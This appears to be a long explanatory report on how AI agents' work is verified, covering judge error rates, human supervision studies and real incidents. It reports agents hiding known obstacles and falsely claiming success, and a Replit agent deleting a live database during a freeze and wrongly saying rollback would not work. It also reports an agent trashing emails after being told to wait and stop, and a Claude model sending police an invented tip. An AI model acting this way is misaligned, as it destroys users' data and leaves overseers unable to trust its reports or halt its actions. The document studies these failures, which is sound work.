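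An agent can also leave a problem it knows about out of its report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a section on what the company calls "blocker deception". According to Mowshowitz, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles. OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in coding and with a broken search tool. If the search tool was broken, a deceptive agent would write its answer as if it had searched, instead of telling the user that it could not.

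The size of the change is less clear. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. Owen points out that the headline does not identify what OpenAI compared it with. Without the underlying rates, a doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, from September 2026, adds "despite claiming they can" in its headline, referring to claims made by the companies that sell the agents rather than by the agents themselves. The research came from Decodo, which sells web access services. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*, explains that Decodo first scored 45 products on how clearly their makers documented ten functions, and then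 tested only selected claims. The average score of 0.43 out of 2 for transactions seems to depend largely on what the makers had documented, although TechRadar presents it as agents failing to complete purchases.

Decodo described some of its practical tests in an opinion piece that The Next Web published through a fee-based programme. The agent with the best documentation score could not get past a simple CAPTCHA, and another agent completed two of ten real tasks. These results are a reason to distrust marketing, but none of the three articles reports how often agents wrongly declared a task finished.

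### Three ways to check an online order

A verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether a task was done. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a 1.7-litre steel kettle, and the agent reaches a page that reads "Thank you for your order". The page is good evidence that the shop accepted an order, but the order could be for a one-litre kettle.

| Question | Test of the final state | Model that reads the trajectory | Person |
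|---|---|---|---|
| Did the shop accept an order? | Looks it up in the shop's records, if the tester has access | Sees the confirmation page | Sees the page or the confirmation email |
| Did the shop charge the card? | Looks for the payment in the records | Sees only what the shop displayed | Can look at the bank account |
| Is it the right kettle? | Compares the product number with one chosen beforehand | Compares the request with the product page | Knows what they wanted and can open the parcel |
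| Did the agent add a warranty? | Finds it only if the test looks for extras | Can see the click that added it, if it examines that screenshot | May notice that the total is too high |

A test of the final state is the most dependable check when the tester controls the software and knows the correct result in advance. Both are true of an imitation shop, but on a real website nobody has written a test for a particular customer's kettle order. The user can still do a partial check by opening the order history in a new window to see what the shop recorded.

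Such tests also reject good work when they are too narrow. Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) found in *AgentRewardBench* that the rule-based checks in common benchmarks tend to under-report how often web agents succeed. For instance, a test that expects one product number would fail an agent that bought the same kettle from another seller. OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints accepted bad work when they gave full marks to an agent that had also uploaded an access key.

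A model that reads the trajectory can work on any website and can assess how the agent reached its result. But it can misread a screenshot just as the agent can, and it may check only the points listed in its instructions. The judge's instructions in the Agent Q experiments, for example, did not include checking the restaurant. Users know what they meant by a request, but checking takes time and people also miss errors.

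### How a verifier's errors add up

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of failed attempts that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Researchers often call false acceptances "false positives" and false rejections "false negatives".

What matters most to a user is how many of the accepted results are wrong, which depends on both rates and on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a verifier checks 100 tasks, wrongly accepting 20% of failures and wrongly rejecting 10% of successes.

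| | Agent succeeds on 70% | Agent succeeds on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 63 | 18 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 2 |
| Failures accepted | 6 | 16 |
| Failures rejected | 24 | 64 |
| Wrong results among those accepted | 6 of 69, about 9% | 16 of 34, about 47% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns. The second agent simply produces many more failures for it to accept by mistake. If s is the agent's success rate, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

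a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − r)s].

The same errors distort benchmark scores. This verifier would report a success rate of 69% for the first agent, which is nearly right, but 34% for the second, whose true rate is 20%. If the verifier's error rates are known, a researcher can correct a measured rate m with

s = (m − a) / (1 − a − r).

For the second agent, this gives (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 20%.

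The agent's own report can also serve as a verifier. In the office test, agents reported 349 of 400 imperfect attempts as done, a false acceptance rate of 87%. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and correctly reports every success. At that false acceptance rate, about 27% of its reports of success would be wrong. A user who ignored the reports and assumed every task was done would be wrong 30% of the time, so the reports add very little. This calculation is somewhat harsh on the agents, because some of the 400 attempts may have lost only a point or two that a user would have overlooked.

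### Judges for live websites

By early 2025, developers were reporting high success rates on WebVoyager, usually with an AI model as the judge. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested leading agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, with people judging the results, and found much lower success rates. Apart from OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The tasks also differed from WebVoyager's, so the drop cannot be attributed to the switch to human judges alone.

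People are too slow and expensive to judge every new agent, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It lists the task's key requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, and uses the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions to decide whether the task was done. It isn't given the agent's final answer, which might describe things that never happened. WebVoyager's judge is given that answer but not the full list of actions. In the original evaluation, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time and WebVoyager's judge 78.7%.

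Lù and Kazemnejad examined such judges more broadly, using 1,302 attempts by four models on five benchmarks. An expert reviewed each attempt for success, side effects and needless repetition. No AI judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted had failed, according to the experts.

### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

The judges have improved since then, mainly by requiring stronger evidence that a task was done. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Microsoft Research called the Universal Verifier. For the kettle order, it would work roughly as follows.

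1. A model writes a list of criteria from the request alone, such as the right capacity, the right material and a completed order. It doesn't see the trajectory at this stage, because it might otherwise choose criteria that suit what the agent did.
2. The model rates every screenshot against every criterion and selects the most relevant ones for each. A product page from early in the task can therefore count as evidence, even if the agent took 100 more steps.
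3. It scores the criteria from the agent's actions, then again with the evidence from the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal that the agent invented something.
4. It looks separately for side effects, such as a warranty nobody requested.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier gives a separate score for how well the agent worked. This is the points the agent earned divided by the points available, leaving out criteria that did not apply. If the kettle was sold out, the agent could get full marks for its work even though the task failed. A company training an agent needs this distinction because penalizing the agent for a sold-out product teaches it nothing useful.

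In one real example, the task was to find a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon. The verifier deducted a point because the agent had written the brand "Cardon" as "Caron".

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with the two older judges on 106 attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, at Online-Mind2Web tasks. At least two people labelled each attempt. The last column of the table applies the formula above to an agent that succeeds on 20% of its tasks.

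| Judge and the model it used | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Wrong results among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 73% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 58% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 65% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 59% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 32% |

With a newer model, the older judges accepted fewer failures but also rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failures than either. But about a third of the results it accepted from a weak agent would still be wrong, and it would reject almost a third of the correct ones.

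The paper also reports a false acceptance rate of 1% on another 140 attempts, but Rosset's team used those attempts while designing the verifier, so the 8% rate is a better guide to new cases. The 8% is still uncertain because it corresponds to about seven errors in 89 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The false rejection rate is based on only about 17 successes.

With so few successes, the share of correct verdicts is misleading. The Universal Verifier was right in 88% of cases, but a verifier that rejected everything would have been right in about 84%. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

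κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A verifier that rejects everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The Universal Verifier scored 0.58 against the human labels, and the people scored between 0.53 and 0.57 against each other. The verifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but both levels of agreement were well below 1.

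Rosset and colleagues then used it to rejudge other benchmark results. Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager fell from 74.6% to 37.9%, and the rate for an agent built on GPT-5 fell from 90.6% to 71.0%. MolmoWeb's 78.2% on the same benchmark also came from an AI judge, so it could be too high.

The new figures could be too low, because the Universal Verifier rejects many successes. Correcting for the error rates in the table would raise Fara-7B's 37.9% to about 49%. But the same correction would raise GPT-5's 71.0% to 103%, which is impossible. The verifier's error rates must therefore vary with the agent or the tasks, so a developer who wants to rely on its verdicts needs to measure its errors on their own agent.

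### Checks that inspect the software

*VeriCUA* (October 2026) tested three judges: a model that reads the screen, checks that a model writes automatically for each task, and the VeriCUA system itself. According to the paper, this system inspects the application before it writes its checks, so it can look for evidence that the agent never displayed on screen.

| Judge | OSWorld: failures accepted | OSWorld: successes rejected | AndroidWorld: failures accepted | AndroidWorld: successes rejected |
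|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the screen | 27.9% | 25.0% | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Automatically written checks | 25.9% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 7.7% | 12.1% |

On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, inspecting the application reduced both false acceptance and false rejection. On OSWorld, it halved false acceptance compared with the screen-reading model but slightly increased false rejection. The checks written automatically in code accepted about as many failures as the screen-reading model did, presumably because a check for the wrong file or setting can pass while the task remains undone.

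VeriCUA can also return no verdict, and the table counts those cases as rejections. On OSWorld it gave a verdict in 78% of cases, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. About half of the remaining attempts had succeeded, so treating them all as failures discards successful work. A company could instead have a person check those 22 cases in every 100, although about nine of the 78 automatic verdicts would still be wrong.

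### Work graded by people

Most of these figures are measured against human judgements, which can also be wrong. When Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the verifier had identified a problem the annotators had missed, though some annotators may have just deferred to it. The researchers also reviewed 30 attempts that the experts for *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful, and disputed eight of them. Part of that disagreement comes from their stricter guidelines, since people can see the same evidence and still disagree about what counts as done.

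Human graders are hardest to replace when a task has no single correct result. Epoch AI graded the work in Hong's November 2026 test by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and neither met the standard for employees.

An earlier round in October tested six models on 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that a person who handed in such work would have to revise it, and that the missing 35% may be the harder part. The average excludes a simple chart-making task, which they removed because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try.

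One error from that round would be difficult for a program to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A test of the final state could confirm that the experiment had run and that the 22% figure was correct, but recognising the mistake required someone to ask why so many answers were missing.

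### Agents that check their own work

Astra had the evidence of its mistake but misinterpreted it. If the same model had reviewed the report, it might well have misinterpreted the evidence again. Hong's November test also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so an agent asked to choose between its draft and a colleague's correction might keep the draft.

Self-checks are still useful for obvious errors, such as a rejected payment that the shop reports in a message. Taking a screenshot after every step, as Anthropic advises, should catch many of these. Self-checks are much less likely to catch a misread number, and taking more screenshots will not correct a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

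One response is to have a separate agent check the work. *TeamBench* (2026) tested this by having one agent review other agents' work and comparing its verdict with a scoring program's. Across 1,083 runs, the reviewers accepted 49.4% of the failed work and rejected 6.6% of the good work. The share of failed work they accepted ranged from 36% to 77%, depending on which company's model was reviewing. At the average rates, about 68% of accepted results would be wrong if the agents succeeded on a fifth of their tasks.

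The reviewers in *TeamBench* made a single pass through the files, whereas verifiers such as Microsoft's examine the whole trajectory criterion by criterion, so the result is weak evidence against those verifiers. Another 942 runs produced no verdict, mostly because of technical errors, timeouts or unfinished reviews. The result still shows that a separate agent can approve work almost by default, much as users approve permission prompts.

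Using two verifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the verifier from the earlier example works alongside a second one with the same error rates, and a result counts only if both accept it. If their errors were independent, the pair would accept only 4% of failures. For the agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks, the share of accepted results that are wrong would fall from 47% to about 16%, but the pair would also reject 19% of successes instead of 10%. If both verifiers read the same blurred screenshot of the kettle's label, however, they would probably make the same mistake, and the second would add little.

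The reply is stronger for checks of the final state, because these use evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent read or believed. The order history would show a one-litre kettle even if the agent had described it as 1.7 litres. Someone still has to specify what the history should contain. A user who asks for an order has mostly done so in the request, but few people could write a test for a good research plan.

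A check of the finished order also comes after the shop has charged the card. That may be early enough for a kettle the user can return, but for a non-refundable flight, the verifier has to compare the request with the summary page before the agent clicks "Confirm".

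## Experiments with people who supervise agents

In small experiments, people who work alongside an agent complete more tasks than the agent does alone, but they often fail to notice when a finished result is wrong. In one experiment, people whose only job was to judge an agent's answers accepted 11 of the 24 wrong ones. In another, programmers left 43 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code, mostly after running checks that could not have revealed them.

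### Sharing the plan and the work

Microsoft's Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype that involves the user in every stage of a task. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Magentic-UI* (2025), the agent first asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a short list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the list, and the agent starts the task only after the user accepts the plan. For example, if the agent plans to search Amazon for a Surface laptop charger, the user can send it to Microsoft's own shop instead.

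The user can take over the browser at any time. The agent is instructed to ask for help only after trying everything else. Before each action, a guard decides whether the user must approve it. Developers mark every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. For example, uploading a file always needs approval, while scrolling never does. A click can have many different effects, so a second model judges each one.

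In the main experiment, a language model simulated the human user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web searches, files and calculations. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Set-up | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user on GPT-4o that had notes on how to solve each task | 51.9% | 10% |

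The agent's results improved considerably, although it rarely asked. But the simulated user also commented on the plan, and it answered the question itself whenever the agent gave no final answer. With the notes, it answered for the agent in 18% of the tasks, which could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained. It also revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks that the agent did answer.

Mozannar and colleagues regard the gains as a lower bound, because real users can step in at any time, not just when the agent asks. That would be true of users as attentive as the simulated one, which read every plan and had a guide to the solution. A user who is also doing other work might add much less.

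Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once. They often edited the plans to add their own preferences, and many wanted more clarifying questions. They liked guards for payments, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting an action. The study recorded opinions and did not compare the results with those of the agent working alone.

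### Taking turns in the browser

CowPilot, a Chrome extension from Carnegie Mellon University, lets the user step in before each action. The agent highlights the element it plans to use, explains why, and goes ahead if the user does nothing for five seconds. The user can instead reject the step, carry out some steps by hand and then let the agent resume. The extension translates the user's clicks and typing into the agent's own list of actions, so the agent has a record of what changed.

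Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena. The human participants were three of the paper's authors.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Steps by the person | Steps by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Person and Llama | 81% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |

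The increase from 48% to 95% is too large to be due to chance, although Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the trials may have affected the comparison. It took about one human step per task. People mostly intervened when the agent was repeating a useless action or had clicked something obviously wrong, such as "Customers" when it was looking for an order.

The evidence that the pair beats a person working alone is much weaker. The difference of six percentage points amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. With the weaker Llama model, the pair did worse than the person alone, although the person did almost half the steps.

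CowPilot reduces the number of clicks users make, but they still have to watch every suggestion. The three authors who tested it also knew the system far better than an ordinary user would. At the end of each task, the agent judged whether it had succeeded and the user could overrule it, so an error that neither noticed would have counted as a success.

### What people miss in a finished task

In the Magentic-UI sessions, many users said they would rather leave the agent running and come back to the result than watch it work. They would then depend on the trace to see what the agent had done. The trace is the version of the trajectory that the agent shows its user, and it includes the plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

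*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The first study apparently used the same sessions as the Magentic-UI interviews, but this time the researchers checked the results and found that the person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong.

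Participants did best at adding a pizza to a cart, with one failure in nine attempts. The participant who failed believed the log, which listed three added items, but the cart held only two. Participants did worst at working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, where ten of twelve attempts failed. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

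The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, the second was a justification of the answer with links to screenshots, and the third was a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked justification and 65% with the list. This ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between displays, but participants' explanations support it. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

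For the last study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace, so that clicking an item opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
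| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy, two more correct judgements, came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The paper's averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display saved about 40 seconds per error found, but left people more confident in their judgements when they missed an error. Both effects are uncertain because there were so few cases, and the 95% interval for the rise in confidence starts at about zero.

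The design may explain the misplaced confidence. A green tick marked each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, so the tick was wrong whenever the trace was. The researchers prepared these marks by hand, and a model that produced them would add its own mistakes.

People at home would probably catch fewer errors than these participants, who knew their job was to judge the answer, could redo the task in a browser and had about five minutes for each one.

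### Checks that could not reveal the defect

Many people who miss an agent's error have done some checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what 36 people with basic or better knowledge of Python did while a coding agent wrote short programs for them. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two, it was wrong and failed an automatic check. In the other two, it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

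The paper distinguishes three kinds of oversight. One of its tasks, a billing program for a gym, shows how they can differ. The program must add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignores refunds too, so it still reports a total of $50 for a member who paid $50 and got $50 back.

- Perceived oversight is how well people think they have checked. A participant might report a confidence of 5 out of 5 that the program meets every requirement.
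- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it. The participant might run the supplied example again, ask the agent to look over its code and test a cancelled charge. None of these need reveal the defect.
- Effective oversight means finding and fixing the defect. The participant could enter a charge and an equal refund, see that the total is not zero, realise why that is wrong and correct the code. Reading the code closely could also work.

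A person who has done only the first two is in the loop but has not caught the error, though the activity log may look much the same as if they had. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with the hidden defects in 71 cases, leaving out two tasks, one of them with a hidden defect, that had no usable outcome or interaction.

| Stage reached | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
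|---|---|---|
| Hidden defect in the code | 71 | – |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed another two defects without a targeted test, bringing the total fixed to 28 (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they never had evidence that revealed the defect. In five they had the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

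Participants' confidence hardly reflected whether they had fixed the defects. Among failures with a confidence rating, 79% were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. Nine of twelve people fixed the billing defect, and their group's average confidence was 4.5. Only one of twelve fixed a defect in a program that merged overlapping classes, yet average confidence was still 4.1. Thoroughness ratings were more useful, at least for comparing the same person's work on different defects. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

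Between the two halves of the session, participants saw how their first three programs had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

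These were short programming tasks with planted defects. The 39% may not carry over to people checking a spreadsheet or an online order, who have different tools, but the reason for most of the failures probably does. For example, a customer who checks an order by rereading the agent's summary will not learn from it that the agent chose the wrong size.

### How developers decide what to review

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, nearly all of them several times a week. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they concern older agents.

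These developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and how closely they reviewed the result depended mainly on where the code would go. One developer whose code became part of a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

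When they couldn't read everything, they relied on shortcuts:

- They reviewed the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier.

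Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary ways to cope with more material than anyone can read. Some can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm. But every hidden defect in the gym programs had passed the automatic check, and people misjudged the aquarium and similar answers because the process looked sensible. People who trust the agent in unfamiliar areas stop checking where they are least able to notice a problem. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small.

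In a later study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they reviewed changes step by step. Several of those interviewed did not read the agent's displayed reasoning closely, and people tended to supervise the agent less closely as they grew more confident in it.

### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents damage the human abilities on which the agents' safety depends. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The experiments support some of the argument's five premises much better than others.

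Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise agents while they run, because tests before release cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do and reviewing the output misses errors. The trace experiments support the point about reviewing output. It is less clear whether supervision during the run works better. CowPilot's results suggest that it can, but its users were experts who watched every step. None of these studies compared live supervision with later review on the same tasks.

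Supervisors have too much to take in because they are judging a fast stream of plans, reasoning and actions while trying to get their own work done. The evidence for this is strong. Participants found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive, and some still felt overwhelmed by the improved display. The developers' shortcuts also support this claim.

Under that load, people may stop thinking critically and approve what looks plausible. The accepted wrong answers and the near-automatic approvals of Claude's permission prompts fit this explanation. But in 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, people made an extra effort to check. Many of them did not have a good idea of what to test, and paying more attention would not necessarily have helped with that.

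Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills that supervision requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for handling its failures. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of the experiments with agents lasted long enough to test the premise. In the experiment on hidden defects, programming skill helped, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Participants got better during the session, though one person interviewed for the same paper reported getting rusty at coding.

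**Poor approvals could train worse agents.** If a company treats approval as a sign of success, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it is plausible. Testing it would require training some agents on approvals from tired reviewers and others on approvals from alert reviewers, then comparing the results.

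The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, namely that adding a person to the process does not ensure that anyone can catch its errors. To show that supervision itself wears people down, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, plant defects in their agents' work, and have a comparison group regularly do the job without an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The improvement after a single round of feedback is some evidence for the objection, since people can learn to choose better what to check. However, they improved after being shown their failures, and everyday use often does not reveal these.

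The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include having users record their own view before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to test reviewers, and enforcing breaks. They also want companies to stop rewarding sheer output. A visible failure has only a brief effect, which suggests that planted errors would have to be frequent to keep people alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

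### What designers can offer

Designers of agents instead try to make supervision easier with plan previews, summaries, well-chosen questions and better traces. So far, the evidence for getting more tasks done is strongest for questions, and there is some evidence that better traces save time. None of the four has been shown to help real people catch more errors.

The people who tried Magentic-UI liked previewing the plan, but the simulated experiment did not separate the effects of plan feedback and help during the task. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites earlier findings that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. In one deployment it describes, engineers approved 82% of the plans, but this rate does not show how carefully they read them. A plan also cannot include a choice that nobody foresaw, such as what to do when the youth price is missing.

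Summaries give people less to read, but they can leave out the step that went wrong. The flowchart shortened the trace, but people recognised errors at the lowest rate when they used it. The list of requirements and assumptions looked better at first, but it made no difference to the number of errors people found in the controlled study.

When an agent asks a question, it names the decision, so the user does not have to find it. The agent in the simulated experiment asked in at most a tenth of the tasks. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 400 attempts in which 20 real users worked with CowPilot, then trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would want to intervene. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. People often realised that they had a preference, such as for a brand of toothpaste, only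 when they saw the agent choose. A question at that moment can let them state it.

However, usefulness ratings do not measure whether users catch errors. These models also learn when people step in, which is not always when they should. If users overlook an estimated price, the model learns not to pause for it. A question is still worth asking only if the user is likely to catch the error.

The most direct attempt to make the trace more useful is to have software search it for the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether an automatic monitor can find important choices that the agent did not report and point to the evidence. A good monitor would show the aquarium visitor that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington. It has to find such choices in the record of actions, because repeating the agent's own account would reproduce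 the false ticks.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar for code, a display of the requirements that no test has covered. In the billing task, the message could be "No test has included a refund." This would help at the stage where most participants went wrong. If everyone had done some checking, and the later stages had gone as they did, participants would have fixed about 40% of the hidden defects through targeted checks, instead of 37%. If all the checking had also been specific to the task, they would have fixed about 65%. That estimate is probably optimistic, since people who need the hint may also be worse at using it. Nobody has yet tested such a display.

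## Deleted data and a false police tip: actions that went wrong

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In February 2026 another agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to a researcher who had told it to wait, and in July 2026 a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. None of the agents stopped itself, but the damage stayed small because a rollback function restored the database, the researcher ran to the computer to stop the email deletions, and a spam filter caught the tip.

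### A database deleted during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days using the agent to build a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. Replit hosted the database too, so the agent could change the live data as well as the app.

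Lemkin then declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. SFist (2025) quotes an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". When he returned to the project, the agent had deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin also accused it of inventing reports and user data to cover up the deletion.

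When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when database queries returned nothing. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, would not work. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's own quick-start guide, a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly. He later told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a statement.

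Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separate databases protect live data even if the agent misunderstands or ignores a freeze.

### An instruction lost in a large inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own Mac mini. After it had performed well on a small test inbox for weeks, she connected it to her real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

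A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule, but Yue explains that it no longer had the rule. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software shortens a long history to make room for new material. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait.

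This is Yue's own diagnosis, not an independent finding, but it fits the circumstances. The agent had obeyed the same kind of instruction on an inbox too small to cause the problem, and agents in OSWorld 2.0 lost track of requirements in a similar way. Compaction does not so easily explain why three new messages failed to stop the agent. The software may have held them until the current series of commands finished, or the model may have received them and continued.

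The command in the screenshot moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored most of them. She had installed OpenClaw herself, so limiting its access was up to her. After Lemkin's case, Replit separated test data from live data, but no company was running OpenClaw for Yue that could add a similar protection.

### A murder tip from an automated test

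Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. These instructions did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report.

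On 18 July 2026 the model reached a page that covered an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect.

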